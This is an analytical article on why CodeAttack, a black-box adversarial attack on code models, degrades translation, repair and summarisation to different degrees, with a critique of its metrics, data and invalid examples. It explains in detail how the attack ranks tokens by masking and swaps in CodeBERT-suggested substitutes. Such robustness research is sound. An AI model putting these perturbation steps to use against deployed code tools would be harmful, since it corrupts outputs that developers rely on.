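# Why adversarial attacks on code models differ in difficulty between translation, program repair and summarisation

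## Translation, repair and summarisation, and how code models are attacked

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns output such as the same program in another language, a corrected version or a description in plain English. An adversarial attack makes a small change, called a perturbation, to the input of a victim model to make its output worse. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, ran one attack on translation, repair and summarisation and observed that translation was the easiest to attack. How much weight that observation deserves depends on what each task requires, which models they attacked and where the data came from.

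### One function, three tasks

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a widely used set of benchmarks, defines the three tasks. Code translation converts code from one programming language to another. Code repair, which some papers call refinement, fixes a bug in code. Code summarisation generates a natural-language comment for a piece of code.

Take a C# method that averages a list of scores:

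```
public double Average(List<int> scores) {
    int total = 0;
    int count = scores.Count;
    foreach (int score in scores) { total += score; }
    return (double) total / count;
}
```

A correct translation into Java looks like this:

```
public double average(List<Integer> scores) {
    int total = 0;
    int count = scores.size();
    for (int score : scores) { total += score; }
    return (double) total / count;
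}
```

The two languages differ in how to get a list's length and how to write the loop. Nearly everything else stays the same in translation, including every variable name.

For repair, suppose the Java programmer forgot the `(double)` in the last line. Java then divides one whole number by another and drops the fraction, so the average of scores 1 and 2 comes out as 1.0. The repair model is given this faulty function and should output the Java version above. The two versions differ by three tokens (a token is the unit a model works with, here a word, a number or a symbol).

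For summarisation, the input is the correct Java function and a good output might be "Returns the mean of a list of scores", which shares almost no text with the input. A good repair is mostly a copy of its input, and a good translation is somewhere in between. This matters because researchers usually grade all three tasks with scores such as BLEU and CodeBLEU, which reward overlap between the output and a reference that a human wrote or approved.

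### The models

Each task maps one sequence of tokens to another, possibly of a different length, so the models are called sequence-to-sequence models. They usually have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), one per token, each reflecting the tokens around it. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the output so far, and in the simplest version it picks the most probable token. Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, treated repair as translation from buggy Java into correct Java. Their model learns P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of an output sequence given an input sequence.

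Generating output one token at a time helps an attacker because a wrong token becomes part of the context for every token after it. A single change to the input can therefore affect the rest of the output.

Training happens in two stages. Pre-training runs on a large body of code with an artificial exercise that needs no human labels, and fine-tuning continues on examples of the actual task. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, the code models that Jha and Reddy attacked, differ mainly in the exercise. (They also attacked RoBERTa, a model of ordinary English text.)

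CodeBERT is an encoder with 125 million parameters. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, pre-trained it on 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation and 6.4 million functions without any. In one task, the model had to predict the 15% of tokens that were hidden in a function and its documentation. In the other, simple language models filled some positions with plausible substitutes, and CodeBERT had to judge whether each token was the original. Neither task involves writing output, so for repair, translation and summarisation, Lu and colleagues attached a decoder with random initial parameters, which had to learn to write from the fine-tuning data alone.

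GraphCodeBERT starts from CodeBERT's parameters and adds data flow, a graph of where each variable's value comes from. In the averaging function, `total` gets its value from `score`, and `score` gets its value from `scores`. Guo, Ren and colleagues (*GraphCodeBERT*, 2020) used data flow because programmers don't always choose informative names, so a model may not be able to infer what a variable holds from its name alone. They hid the links of a fifth of the variables and trained the model to restore them. They also trained it to match each variable in the graph to its place in the code. GraphCodeBERT, too, needs a new decoder for translation and repair.

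CodeT5's encoder and decoder are both pre-trained. In *CodeT5*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it to detect which tokens are identifiers (the names of variables, functions and the like) and to recover them when hidden. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) describes the recovery task as hiding all the identifiers in a piece of code, much as an obfuscation tool would, and having the model supply them. CodeT5 is also trained to fill in hidden stretches of code, write comments from code and write code from comments, so it has been trained on something close to summarisation before any fine-tuning.

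The models also differ in the languages they were pre-trained on. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were pre-trained on Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, but not C#, which is one side of the translation task. CodeT5's pre-training data did include C#. A gap between these models on C# input could partly reflect this difference and have little to do with data flow or identifiers.

These models date from 2020 and 2021, and results on them are now out of date. General-purpose large language models have since taken over much of this work. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 robustness studies, describes models such as GPT-4 as able to do a wide range of tasks without fine-tuning. Researchers still use the older models and datasets, though. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) builds on CodeT5's encoder, and *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning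 in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) takes its translation and summarisation training data from CodeXGLUE.

### What a compiler ignores and a model may not

Jha and Reddy take from Casalnuovo and colleagues (2020) the idea that source code has two channels because it has two audiences, machines and people. The formal channel is the precise part that a compiler or interpreter turns into behaviour. The natural channel is the comments, variable names and function names, which are meant for human readers.

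Renaming `total` to `v7` throughout the averaging function doesn't change what the compiled program computes. A compiler uses a variable's name only to match each occurrence to its declaration, so any consistent spelling works equally well. A code model has no such step and receives `total` and `v7` as different tokens with different vectors. In its training data, `total` appeared near sums and averages, while `v7` mostly didn't. If the model has learned to rely on that association, renaming the variable removes evidence it was using.

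Lu and colleagues tested code search, in which a model must find the function that matches an English description. When they replaced function and variable names in Python code with placeholders, CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.869 to 0.507. This measure averages a score over all queries, with 1 if the right function comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on. Search is not one of the three tasks, and function names are an extreme case because they often state the function's purpose. Still, a drop this large suggests that the model does not mainly track what the code does.

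Models can also fail in the opposite way, barely changing their answer when the code's behaviour changes. Guo and colleagues took a function that computes both the sum and the mean of an array and returns the sum. They changed the last line to return the mean, then tested whether models still judged the comment "Return sum value of an array" to fit. A version of GraphCodeBERT without data flow gave a probability of 0.86, almost the same as before the edit (0.87). With data flow, the probability was 0.46, just under the threshold of 0.5. Guo and colleagues chose this single example to make their case, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

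### Kinds of perturbation

The averaging function is long enough to show the main kinds.

A character edit inserts, deletes or swaps a symbol. In a function that averages scores, deleting the `+` from `total += score` makes the function divide the last score by the number of scores. Deleting a bracket would stop it compiling.

Renaming replaces an identifier with a near-synonym (`sum`), a neutral label (`var1`) or random letters. Attackers often search for the name that most degrades the model's output.

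Dead code is code that never affects a program's result, such as an unused variable or a block under `if (false)`, but it still gives the model extra tokens to process.

Statement exchange swaps lines that don't depend on each other. For example, it can swap the lines that set `total` and `count`, because neither uses the other's value.

Renaming, dead code and statement exchange are semantics-preserving transformations, meaning that they don't change the program's behavior when done correctly. Asgari and colleagues restricted their review to such transformations and counted 121 of them. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies and dead code in 64.5%. Simple rewrites, a group that includes statement exchange and changes such as turning `a += b` into `a = a + b`, appeared in 36%.

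Character edits are often hard to classify as attacks on either the natural or the formal channel. Jha and Reddy say that their attack works in the natural channel, and they compare an extra or missing operator to a typo. A human skimming the code may well see it that way, but a compiler will either reject the program or build a different one, so an operator edit affects the formal channel whatever the attacker intended. If a translation model faithfully translates the edited line `total = score`, it's not obvious that the model has made a mistake.

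### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and read its gradients. A gradient measures, for each number in the input vectors, how much the model's error would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. This shows the attacker which tokens matter and which way to push them. But code consists of discrete tokens, so the attacker still has to find a real name or symbol that lies roughly in that direction.

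In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The attacker proceeds by systematic trial and error, changing a token, querying the model again, and keeping the change if the output got worse. The attacker therefore also has to keep the number of queries low.

Jha and Reddy work in the black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, architecture, gradients, training data or loss function. Their attacker does see the model's output probabilities as well as its output, which is a fairly generous reading of "black-box". Someone attacking a service that returns only text would have less information, because they couldn't tell when a change had made the model less confident without altering its answer.

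Earlier attacks on code models include gradient-based search (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2020) and renaming with greedy and genetic search (Yang and colleagues, 2022), both cited by Jha and Reddy. Most of the earlier work targeted classifiers, such as models that label a function as defective or sound.

### The datasets

The translation data in CodeXGLUE consists of 11,800 pairs of Java and C# functions, 1,000 of them for testing. The functions are short, averaging about 39 tokens in Java and 46 in C#. They come from open-source projects, among them the search library Lucene, that developers wrote in Java and later ported to C#. Lu and colleagues paired functions that had the same signature and sat in classes and folders with the same or similar names. They then dropped pairs if the number of shared tokens was less than a third of the function's length. As a result, the reference translation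 shares a good deal of wording with the input. In the example they print, the class name and the parameter name are identical in both languages.

Summarisation data usually comes from CodeSearchNet, a corpus of functions from public GitHub repositories in six programming languages. The reference summary is the first paragraph of the developer's documentation for the function. Lu and colleagues removed entries whose code did not parse or whose documentation text was not in English, contained web links, or was shorter than 3 tokens or longer than 256. This left about 165,000 Java functions for training and 11,000 for testing. Feng and colleagues pre-trained CodeBERT on the training part of the same corpus, so the model had already been trained on many pairs of code and comments before it was fine-tuned to summarise.

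The repair data comes from Tufano and colleagues, who searched GitHub's records from 2011 to 2017 for changes whose message combined "fix" or "solve" with a word like "bug" or "error". They extracted each Java method before and after the change. Two of them checked a sample of 384 changes by hand and found that 97.6% were real bug fixes. Jha and Reddy used the set of 58,350 pairs of at most 50 tokens, in which the reference is the developer's committed fix.

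Tufano and colleagues did not leave the code as developers wrote it. They found the variety of names in millions of methods too large for their model to learn from, so they replaced the names with numbered placeholders in order of appearance: `METHOD_1`, `VAR_1`, `VAR_2`, and likewise `STRING_1` or `INT_1` for literal values. They also removed all comments. An exception covers 272 very frequent items, which they call idioms and keep as they are, such as `i`, `size`, `0` and `String`. In this form the faulty averaging function, which at 44 tokens would fit the short set, reads roughly as follows (assuming that `List` is on the list of idioms and that `total`, `count` and the other names are not):

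```
public double METHOD_1(List<Integer> VAR_1) {
    int VAR_2 = 0;
    int VAR_3 = VAR_1.size();
    for (int VAR_4 : VAR_1) { VAR_2 += VAR_4; }
    return VAR_2 / VAR_3;
}
```

A table for each pair maps placeholders to the real names, so that software can restore those names in the model's output. This works only for names in the buggy method. A fix that calls a method not named there would contain a placeholder missing from the table, unless that method is an idiom. The data is therefore skewed towards fixes that rearrange existing code, like restoring the missing `(double)`.

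The placeholders remove most of the natural channel before an attack on a repair model begins. The name `VAR_2` gives no hint that a variable holds a running total, for example, so renaming it cannot take useful information away from the model. Renaming can still lower the repair score, because a model fine-tuned on this data has seen nearly every variable called `VAR_` and a number, and an ordinary name makes the input unlike its fine-tuning examples. The drop would then measure how the model copes with an unfamiliar format, rather than how much it relies on meaningful names in real code.

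## The experiment that found translation easiest to attack

Jha and Reddy released their paper in 2022 and published it in 2023 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Most of it compares their attack, CodeAttack, with two older attacks designed for English text. The ranking of the three tasks is a by-product, covered in three sentences of the discussion.

### How CodeAttack chooses its changes

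Let X be the original code, X′ the altered code and δ the change between them. F(X) is the victim model's output for X, and Q is a score for the quality of an output. Jha and Reddy set the attacker this problem:

```
choose δ to maximise   Q(F(X)) − Q(F(X′)),   where X′ = X + δ

subject to   ‖δ‖ ≤ θ
             Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε
             Q(F(X)) − Q(F(X′)) ≥ φ
```

The attacker wants the largest possible drop in quality. The change can be no larger than θ, the altered code's similarity to the original must be at least ε, and the attack succeeds only if the drop reaches φ.

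Trying every possible change would take far too long. The C# averaging function has 45 tokens, and if each had 50 possible replacements, there would be almost 2.5 million ways to change just two of them. CodeAttack therefore finds the tokens that most affect the victim model's output and changes those one at a time.

To find these tokens, it hides each input token in turn behind a mask (a blank) and runs the victim model again. It then compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible output tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The influence of token xᵢ is:

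```
I(xᵢ) = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) − (o′₁ + o′₂ + … + o′q)
```

Here o₁ to oₙ are the logits of the n output tokens for the full input, and o′₁ to o′q are those of the q output tokens when xᵢ is hidden. In an invented example, suppose the logits for the Java translation of the averaging function add up to 400. If hiding the `total` in the loop lowers the sum to 350, that token has an influence of 50. If hiding `public` lowers the sum to 395, `public` has an influence of only 5, so CodeAttack tries `total` first.

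One weakness of this formula is that n and q can differ, because hiding a token can make the output longer or shorter. A shorter output has fewer logits to add up, so if the logits are positive, a token can get a high influence score just by shortening the output. The ranking is still useful, at least in translation. When Jha and Reddy attacked random tokens instead of highly ranked ones in C# to Java translation, quality fell by less and the attack needed more queries.

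CodeAttack gets its replacements from CodeBERT, which learned to fill in masked tokens during pre-training. It masks the chosen token, asks CodeBERT what could go there and keeps the 50 most probable answers. A filter then shortens this list by sorting tokens into keywords (such as `return`), identifiers, arguments (numbers, strings and characters) and operators, which here include brackets and semicolons. An identifier can only replace an identifier, and a keyword can only replace a keyword. The number of operators may change by at most one:

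```
|Op(v)| − 1 ≤ |Op(s)| ≤ |Op(v)| + 1
```

In this rule, v is the original token, s is the substitute and |Op(·)| is the number of operators in each. The rule would allow `sum` as a substitute for `total`, but not `int`, because `int` is a keyword. It would also allow `total)`, because that adds only one operator.

The filter compares only the two tokens, not the rest of the function. If CodeAttack changes `total += score` to `sum += score`, the other two mentions of `total` stay as they are, and the function adds to a variable that doesn't exist. Consistent renaming, by contrast, leaves a program's behaviour the same.

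CodeAttack tries the remaining substitutes in turn and runs the victim model on each altered version. It stops as soon as one lowers the quality by φ within the limits on size and similarity. If none does, it keeps a substitute and moves on to the next token in the ranking. The search is greedy, so it never undoes an earlier choice.

Because of this stopping rule, CodeAttack doesn't solve the maximisation problem above. It stops at the first drop that is large enough, and Jha and Reddy do not report the value of φ they used. An attack that kept searching within the same limits might have done more damage.

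The attacker may also need more information than the black-box setting implies. Jha and Reddy measure the final drop by comparing the model's outputs with a reference translation or summary. If the search uses the same score, as their notation suggests, the attacker must already have that reference. A researcher testing a model has it, but an outsider attacking a real service usually wouldn't.

### Settings and scores

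Jha and Reddy attacked CodeT5 and CodeBERT in all three tasks, GraphCodeBERT in translation and repair, and RoBERTa in summarisation. They used public fine-tuned versions of CodeT5 and fine-tuned the other models themselves. These models are now outdated, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

CodeAttack could change at most 40% of the tokens, which would be 18 tokens in the averaging function. The cosine similarity between the original and altered code had to be at least 0.5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These limits are loose, but CodeAttack usually stopped well below 40%. It changed about two tokens per function on average in translation and repair.

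The table gives the average scores before and after the attack. Translation and repair use CodeBLEU, and summarisation uses BLEU.

| Task | CodeT5 | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, C# to Java | 73.99 → 61.72 | 71.16 → 54.14 | 66.80 → 38.81 | not attacked |
| Translation, Java to C# | 87.03 → 66.97 | 83.48 → 66.98 | 82.40 → 58.88 | not attacked |
| Repair, Java | 61.13 → 53.21 | 61.33 → 52.02 | 62.16 → 51.97 | not attacked |
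| Summarisation, PHP | 20.06 → 11.06 | 19.76 → 10.88 | not attacked | 19.06 → 10.98 |
| Summarisation, Python | 20.36 → 7.97 | 26.17 → 18.69 | not attacked | 17.01 → 9.50 |
| Summarisation, Java | 19.77 → 11.21 | 17.65 → 14.69 | not attacked | 16.47 → 11.74 |

The paper's main text covers C# to Java translation, program repair and PHP summarisation, and the other rows come from the appendix. The models lost an average of 19 points in translation and about 9 in each of the other two tasks, so translation was the easiest of the three to attack when measured in points.

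The order is the same for the two older attacks. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which in code can turn `public` into `audiences`. It lowered the models' scores by about 12 points in C# to Java translation, 6 in repair and 5 in PHP summarisation. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model trained on English, and it lowered the scores by about 18, 9 and 8 points. So the ranking doesn't seem to result from how CodeAttack picks its substitutes.

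Translation wasn't the easiest task to attack for every model and language. Under CodeAttack, CodeT5 lost 12.39 points in Python summarisation and 12.27 in C# to Java translation. These losses are nearly equal, but CodeT5 also lost more points in Python summarisation than in C# to Java translation under both older attacks. In Java to C# translation, however, it lost 20 points under CodeAttack.

A few of the numbers are doubtful. Jha and Reddy give CodeT5's drop in PHP summarisation as 9.59 points, but the scores in the table differ by exactly 9. The table's starting score of 20.06 is probably a typo, because an earlier version of the paper has 20.66, which fits the stated drop.

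The discrepancy in the Java to C# results is a bigger problem. In the earlier version, CodeAttack lowered CodeT5's score to 68.81 and GraphCodeBERT's to 64.87. The later version lists these scores under BERT-Attack and gives lower ones for CodeAttack. With either set of numbers, the models lost more points in Java to C# translation than in repair, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

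### The explanation that Jha and Reddy give

Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is easier to attack than repair or summarisation. They say repair is harder to attack, though not impossible, because it aims to fix bugs in the code. They don't explain the summarisation result and only add that its BLEU score falls by almost 50%. That figure is a percentage of the starting score, whereas the drops they report for translation ("around 20%") and repair ("10%") are in CodeBLEU points.

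No experiment in the paper tests the explanation for repair. If it means that a repair model treats the attacker's edit as one more bug and fixes it, the paper could have tested this by counting how often the models undid the edit, or by comparing edits close to the original bug with edits elsewhere in the function. The follow-up experiments on which tokens to attack, which filter rules help and how many changes to allow all used C# to Java translation, so they can't show what is special about repair.

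Repair models may also resist the attack because the repair data uses placeholder names, which leave an attacker few meaningful names to corrupt. The experiment can't separate the effect of the repair task from the effect of how Tufano and colleagues prepared the data.

Jha and Reddy say more about the differences between models. They think CodeT5 is the most robust because it learned to recover hidden identifiers during pre-training. GraphCodeBERT relies on the links between variables, and they argue that renaming variables disrupts those links. Their argument fits the C# to Java results, where GraphCodeBERT lost 11 points more than CodeBERT, but in repair it lost less than one point more.

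The CodeAttack paper also claims that CodeT5 is more robust, and GraphCodeBERT the most fragile, in all three tasks. But its summarisation experiments left out GraphCodeBERT, and CodeT5 lost more points than CodeBERT and RoBERTa in all three summarisation languages. The difference is tiny in PHP, where CodeAttack changed about 10 tokens per function when attacking CodeT5 and fewer than 3 for the other two models. In Python it is about 5 points. A model that looks robust in one task can therefore look fragile in another, which makes it risky to compare tasks using different sets of models.

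### Broken code among the adversarial examples

A lower score is easiest to interpret when the altered program is still valid and does the same thing as before. Many of CodeAttack's altered programs don't meet this standard.

Jha and Reddy asked three annotators to check the syntax of altered code. On average, the annotators judged 70% of CodeAttack's C# samples, 60% of its Java samples and 76.19% of its Python samples to be syntactically correct. The percentages were lower for the two older attacks.

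These percentages are rough. Jha and Reddy drew 60 samples for each attack, apparently spread over the three languages, which would be about 20 per language. If 12 of 20 samples are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 80%.

Jha and Reddy relied on human annotators because the datasets contain isolated functions that can't be compiled. But a parser can check a function's grammar without compiling it. Lu and colleagues had already filtered the summarisation data this way, so Jha and Reddy should have been able to check many more samples automatically. The annotators also did not check any PHP, the language of the main summarisation results, and Jha and Reddy do not break the figures down by task.

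Syntax is also only part of the problem. One of the examples that Jha and Reddy print comes from a C# function that adds blank cells to a spreadsheet. CodeAttack changed the start of its loop:

```
before:  for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)
after:   for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)
```

The original sets the counter `j` to zero. The altered version isn't valid C#, because it has a comparison where the language requires a starting value. It also uses a variable, `jj`, that doesn't exist. The translation's CodeBLEU score fell 12.96 points from 76.3.

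Other examples have correct syntax but still wouldn't compile. One changed `if (msgB < 0)` to `if (msgB = 0)`, which lowered the score from 77.09 by about 21 points. C# rejects this because `=` makes the condition an assignment, which produces a number, and an `if` condition must be true or false. Another changed `byte b` to `bytes b`, which lowered a perfect score of 100 by 20.04 points, but C# has no built-in type called `bytes`. None of the altered C# functions printed in the paper would compile. The annotators' figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many samples are valid programs, and so also on how many still behave as before.

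The printed summarisation example is a Java method that the model originally summarised as "Makes sure the fast-path emits in order". After the attack, the model wrote "dddddsssss". CodeAttack had made eight changes in the part of the method shown. One turned `enter()` into `exit()`, which would change what the method does if both functions exist. Another turned `else` into `catch`, which Java doesn't allow there. A good model should still produce English words for this input, but it's less clear that it should produce the original summary.

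In the earlier version of the paper, Jha and Reddy required adversarial code to follow the syntax of the programming language. In the published version, they instead require that the change not affect how a human understands the code.

They have some evidence that their examples meet the second standard. Three annotators looked at a shuffled set of 50 original and altered Java and C# samples and classified 72.1% of them as original. They rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 for how understandable it was and 0.71 out of 1 for consistency with the original. The 72.1% is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the samples really were original. If half of them were, and the annotators recognised every one, only about 44% of the altered samples passed as original.

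Na, Choi and Lee argue in *DIP* for a stricter standard, under which an adversarial example of code must compile and keep the meaning of the original. Their own attack inserts dead code, which can meet both conditions. A large share of CodeAttack's examples wouldn't meet this standard.

The looser standard is defensible, since programmers make typos and a useful tool should cope with unfinished code. But an attack that uses typos tests how models handle damaged input rather than whether they understand working programs. Jha and Reddy acknowledge that a model could avoid these attacks by compiling or running the code first.

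### Other differences between the tasks

GraphCodeBERT was the most fragile model in translation and the only one of the three code models missing from summarisation, which makes translation look worse by comparison. For CodeT5 and CodeBERT alone, the average loss was 14.6 points in C# to Java translation (instead of 19 for all three models), 8.6 in repair and 8.9 in PHP summarisation. Leaving out GraphCodeBERT narrows the gap considerably, but translation still has the largest loss.

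The main results also use a different input language for each task: C# for translation, Java for repair and PHP for summarisation. The appendix gives results for all three tasks with Java as the input. In those results, CodeT5 lost 20.1 points in translation, 7.9 in repair and 8.6 in summarisation, while CodeBERT lost 16.5, 9.3 and 3.0. Even allowing for the doubts about the Java to C# scores, the input language doesn't seem to explain the ranking.

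The source of the functions is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference in difficulty. The translation data covers only a few projects, so models may have learned patterns specific to those projects during fine-tuning. The same edit might affect a model differently in each of the three datasets even if the task were the same.

The functions also differ in length, and those for translation and repair are short. Jha and Reddy give no average for summarisation, but the Java example they print has more than 100 tokens even with part of it cut. Changing two tokens affects about 4% of a 46-token function (the C# average) and just over 1% of a 150-token one. Summarisation could therefore look harder to attack simply because a similar number of edits changes a smaller share of each function.

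Jha and Reddy also used CodeBLEU to compare the altered inputs with the originals, and this gave the opposite result. The PHP functions in summarisation scored about 53, while the C# functions in translation and the Java functions in repair scored between 65 and 69, so by this measure the attack changed the PHP inputs the most. It's therefore hard to say which task faced the strongest attack, even though the limits were the same for all three.

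Another complication is that CodeBERT generated the substitutes for all three tasks, although its pre-training included no C#. CodeBERT was also one of the victim models and the starting point for GraphCodeBERT, so its substitutes may affect these two models differently than they affect CodeT5. Jha and Reddy did not try another source of substitutes within CodeAttack, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

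A cleaner experiment would test the same models on the same Java functions with the same edits, and have them translate, repair and summarise each one. It would also need a way to compare the damage across tasks, because a ten-point drop in CodeBLEU isn't necessarily equivalent to a ten-point drop in BLEU.

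## What it means for one task to be easier to attack

Jha and Reddy ranked the tasks by how many points the models lost, and by that measure translation was the easiest to attack. Their results allow four other comparisons, in which summarisation is the easiest to attack once and repair three times.

### Five measures, three rankings

Let s be a model's score on the original inputs and s′ its score on the altered ones. The five measures are:

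```
absolute drop    =  s − s′                     (in points)
relative drop    =  (s − s′) / s               (as a share of the starting score)
success rate     =  successful attacks / attacked inputs
queries          =  runs of the victim model per attacked input
tokens changed   =  tokens altered per adversarial example
```

For the first three, a higher value means an easier task. For queries and tokens changed, a lower value does.

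The table applies them to CodeAttack's main results. Each cell averages the results for CodeT5, CodeBERT and a third model, GraphCodeBERT for translation and repair or RoBERTa for summarisation. Each drop is the printed score before the attack minus the printed score after it.

| Measure | Translation | Repair | Summarisation | Easiest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop (points) | (12.27 + 17.02 + 27.99) / 3 = 19.09 | (7.92 + 9.31 + 10.19) / 3 = 9.14 | (9.00 + 8.88 + 8.08) / 3 = 8.65 | Translation |
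| Relative drop (%) | (16.58 + 23.92 + 41.90) / 3 = 27.47 | (12.96 + 15.18 + 16.39) / 3 = 14.84 | (44.87 + 44.94 + 42.39) / 3 = 44.07 | Summarisation |
| Success rate (%) | (89.3 + 97.7 + 98) / 3 = 95.00 | (99.36 + 99.39 + 99.52) / 3 = 99.42 | (82.8 + 88.32 + 87.51) / 3 = 86.21 | Repair |
| Queries | (36.84 + 26.43 + 20.60) / 3 = 27.96 | (30.68 + 25.98 + 24.67) / 3 = 27.11 | (314.87 + 204.46 + 183.22) / 3 = 234.18 | Repair |
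| Tokens changed | (2.55 + 1.68 + 1.64) / 3 = 1.96 | (2.11 + 1.64 + 1.67) / 3 = 1.81 | (10.1 + 2.57 + 2.62) / 3 = 5.10 | Repair |

Only the absolute drop supports the published ranking. The easiest task under each measure stays the same when the averages cover only CodeT5 and CodeBERT, so the different third model in summarisation doesn't explain why the other measures fail to support the ranking.

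Some of the gaps between tasks are too small to mean much. The absolute drops for repair and summarisation differ by half a point, and attacking repair took fewer queries than attacking translation, but by less than one query. The large differences are that translation had the largest absolute drop, summarisation had the largest relative drop, and summarisation took many more queries to attack.

### Points lost and shares lost

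A model can't lose more points than it starts with, so its starting score limits the absolute drop. The summarisation models started at 19.6 BLEU on average, so they could have lost at most 19.6 points, barely more than the 19.1 that the translation models did lose. For summarisation to rank as the easiest task to attack by this measure, CodeAttack would have had to remove more than 97% of the models' score.

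Dividing the drop by the starting score removes this ceiling and makes summarisation the easiest task to attack, though its lead depends on the model and the programming language. In the appendix, the relative drop in summarisation ranges from 17% (CodeBERT on Java) to 61% (CodeT5 on Python). When all three tasks took Java functions as input, translation was still the easiest to attack for CodeBERT, which lost 20% in translation, 17% in summarisation and 15% in repair. CodeT5 lost 23% in translation, 43% in summarisation and 13% in repair.

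Relative drops can also make trivial losses look serious. Suppose one summarisation model falls from 4 BLEU to 2 and another falls from 20 to 12. The first has lost 50% of its score and the second 40%, but the first was close to useless before the attack.

Another problem is that the division assumes a worthless output scores zero. Suppose an unrelated Java method would score 20 against the reference. A fall from 70 to 45 would then erase half of the model's 50-point margin over that method, although the relative drop is only 36%.

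### Where success begins

A success rate counts each attack as either a success or a failure, so it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. For CodeAttack, the threshold is φ, the smallest drop that counts as a success, but Jha and Reddy did not report its value.

Their averages suggest that it was low. The older attack TextFooler succeeded on 58.84% of the repair inputs when the victim was CodeT5, and the average loss was 3.53 points. If every success cost at least φ points and no failure raised the score, 0.5884 × φ can't be more than 3.53, so φ can't be more than 6. (This assumes that they set φ in points, used the same φ for every attack and averaged the losses over individual functions.)

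The choice of φ can reverse a ranking. Imagine that an attack on translation costs half of the functions 36 points and the other half 2 points, while an attack on repair costs every function 9 points. The average losses are 19 and 9 points, as in CodeAttack's results. The success rates would be:

| φ | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 100% |
| 5 points | 50% | 100% |
| 20 points | 50% | 0% |

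The real data show signs of this kind of uneven damage. When TextFooler attacked GraphCodeBERT in translation, the model lost 20.29 points on average, but only 38.70% of the attacks succeeded. In repair, it lost 7.92 points and 78.92% of the attacks succeeded. Unless φ differed between the tasks, the damage in translation must have been concentrated in fewer functions.

Across the three victim models, TextFooler succeeded on an average of 73% of inputs in repair, 63% in summarisation and 39% in translation. By that measure, translation was the hardest task to attack. BERT-Attack also had its highest success rate in repair.

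Success rates near 100% also hide differences between models. CodeAttack's three rates for repair all lie between 99.3% and 99.6%, even though GraphCodeBERT lost over two points more than CodeT5.

### What an attack costs

The number of queries depends heavily on the length of the function. To find the influential tokens, CodeAttack needs one query for the original function and one for each of its n tokens. With its limits of 40% of the tokens and 50 substitutes per token, the most it can need is about:

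```
1 + n + 50 × 0.4n  =  1 + 21n
```

That comes to 967 queries for a 46-token function and 3,151 for a 150-token one. Attacks usually stop long before this limit, but a long function tends to take more queries than a short one, even if the model is just as easy to fool. Since the functions in the summarisation data seem to be longer, part of the gap between 234 queries and 28 probably comes from length.

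The published query counts are hard to reconcile with this procedure. Attacks on C# to Java translation average between 21 and 37 queries, fewer than the 46 tokens in an average C# function. These counts can't include one query per hidden token unless the attacked functions were unusually short. If Jha and Reddy left those queries out, attacks on all three tasks require more queries than they reported, and the difference is largest for long functions.

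For attacks that only rename identifiers, the number of queries needed depends on how many identifiers the code has. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran five attacks on three tasks in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* and found that queries rose with the number of identifiers in every task. If a greedy attack tries 30 new names for each of 10 identifiers and fails, it has used about 300 queries. Success rates generally rose with the number of identifiers too, presumably because more names give the attacker more chances. A function with many identifiers can therefore look hard to attack when difficulty is measured by queries, but easy when it is measured by success rate.

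Counting changed tokens has a different weakness because it treats all edits as equal. In the averaging function, harmlessly renaming `total` counts as three changed tokens, while deleting the `+`, which makes the result wrong, counts as one. The count also depends on φ, because an attack that must do more damage before it stops usually has to change more tokens.

### Meaning kept in the input and lost in the output

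None of these five measures checks whether the altered input still means the same thing. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) included that check in their definition of a successful attack in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They studied translation from French, German and Czech into English, and argued that an adversarial change should preserve the meaning of the source text but cause the translation to lose it.

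Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y the reference translation and M(x) the model's translation of x. The function s_src gives the similarity of two source sentences, and s_tgt gives the similarity of two translations, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss in the target is:

```
d_tgt  =  0                                                if s_tgt(y, M(x′)) ≥ s_tgt(y, M(x))

d_tgt  =  [s_tgt(y, M(x)) − s_tgt(y, M(x′))] / s_tgt(y, M(x))      otherwise
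```

This is the relative drop, with any improvement counted as zero. The score for the whole attack is:

```
S  =  s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt
```

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, or equivalently, if d_tgt > 1 − s_src. This means the translation must lose a larger share of its meaning than the source sentence did.

In one example, the attack swapped or repeated letters in three words of a French sentence about people who reinvest money by filing more lawsuits, such as changing "directement" to "dierctement". The altered sentence kept a similarity of 0.8089 to the original. The model's translation of the original was already poor: "They direct it directly by engaging more cases". For the altered sentence, it produced only "de plus." The relative loss was 0.8406. Adding this to the similarity gives an S of 1.65, so the attack succeeded.

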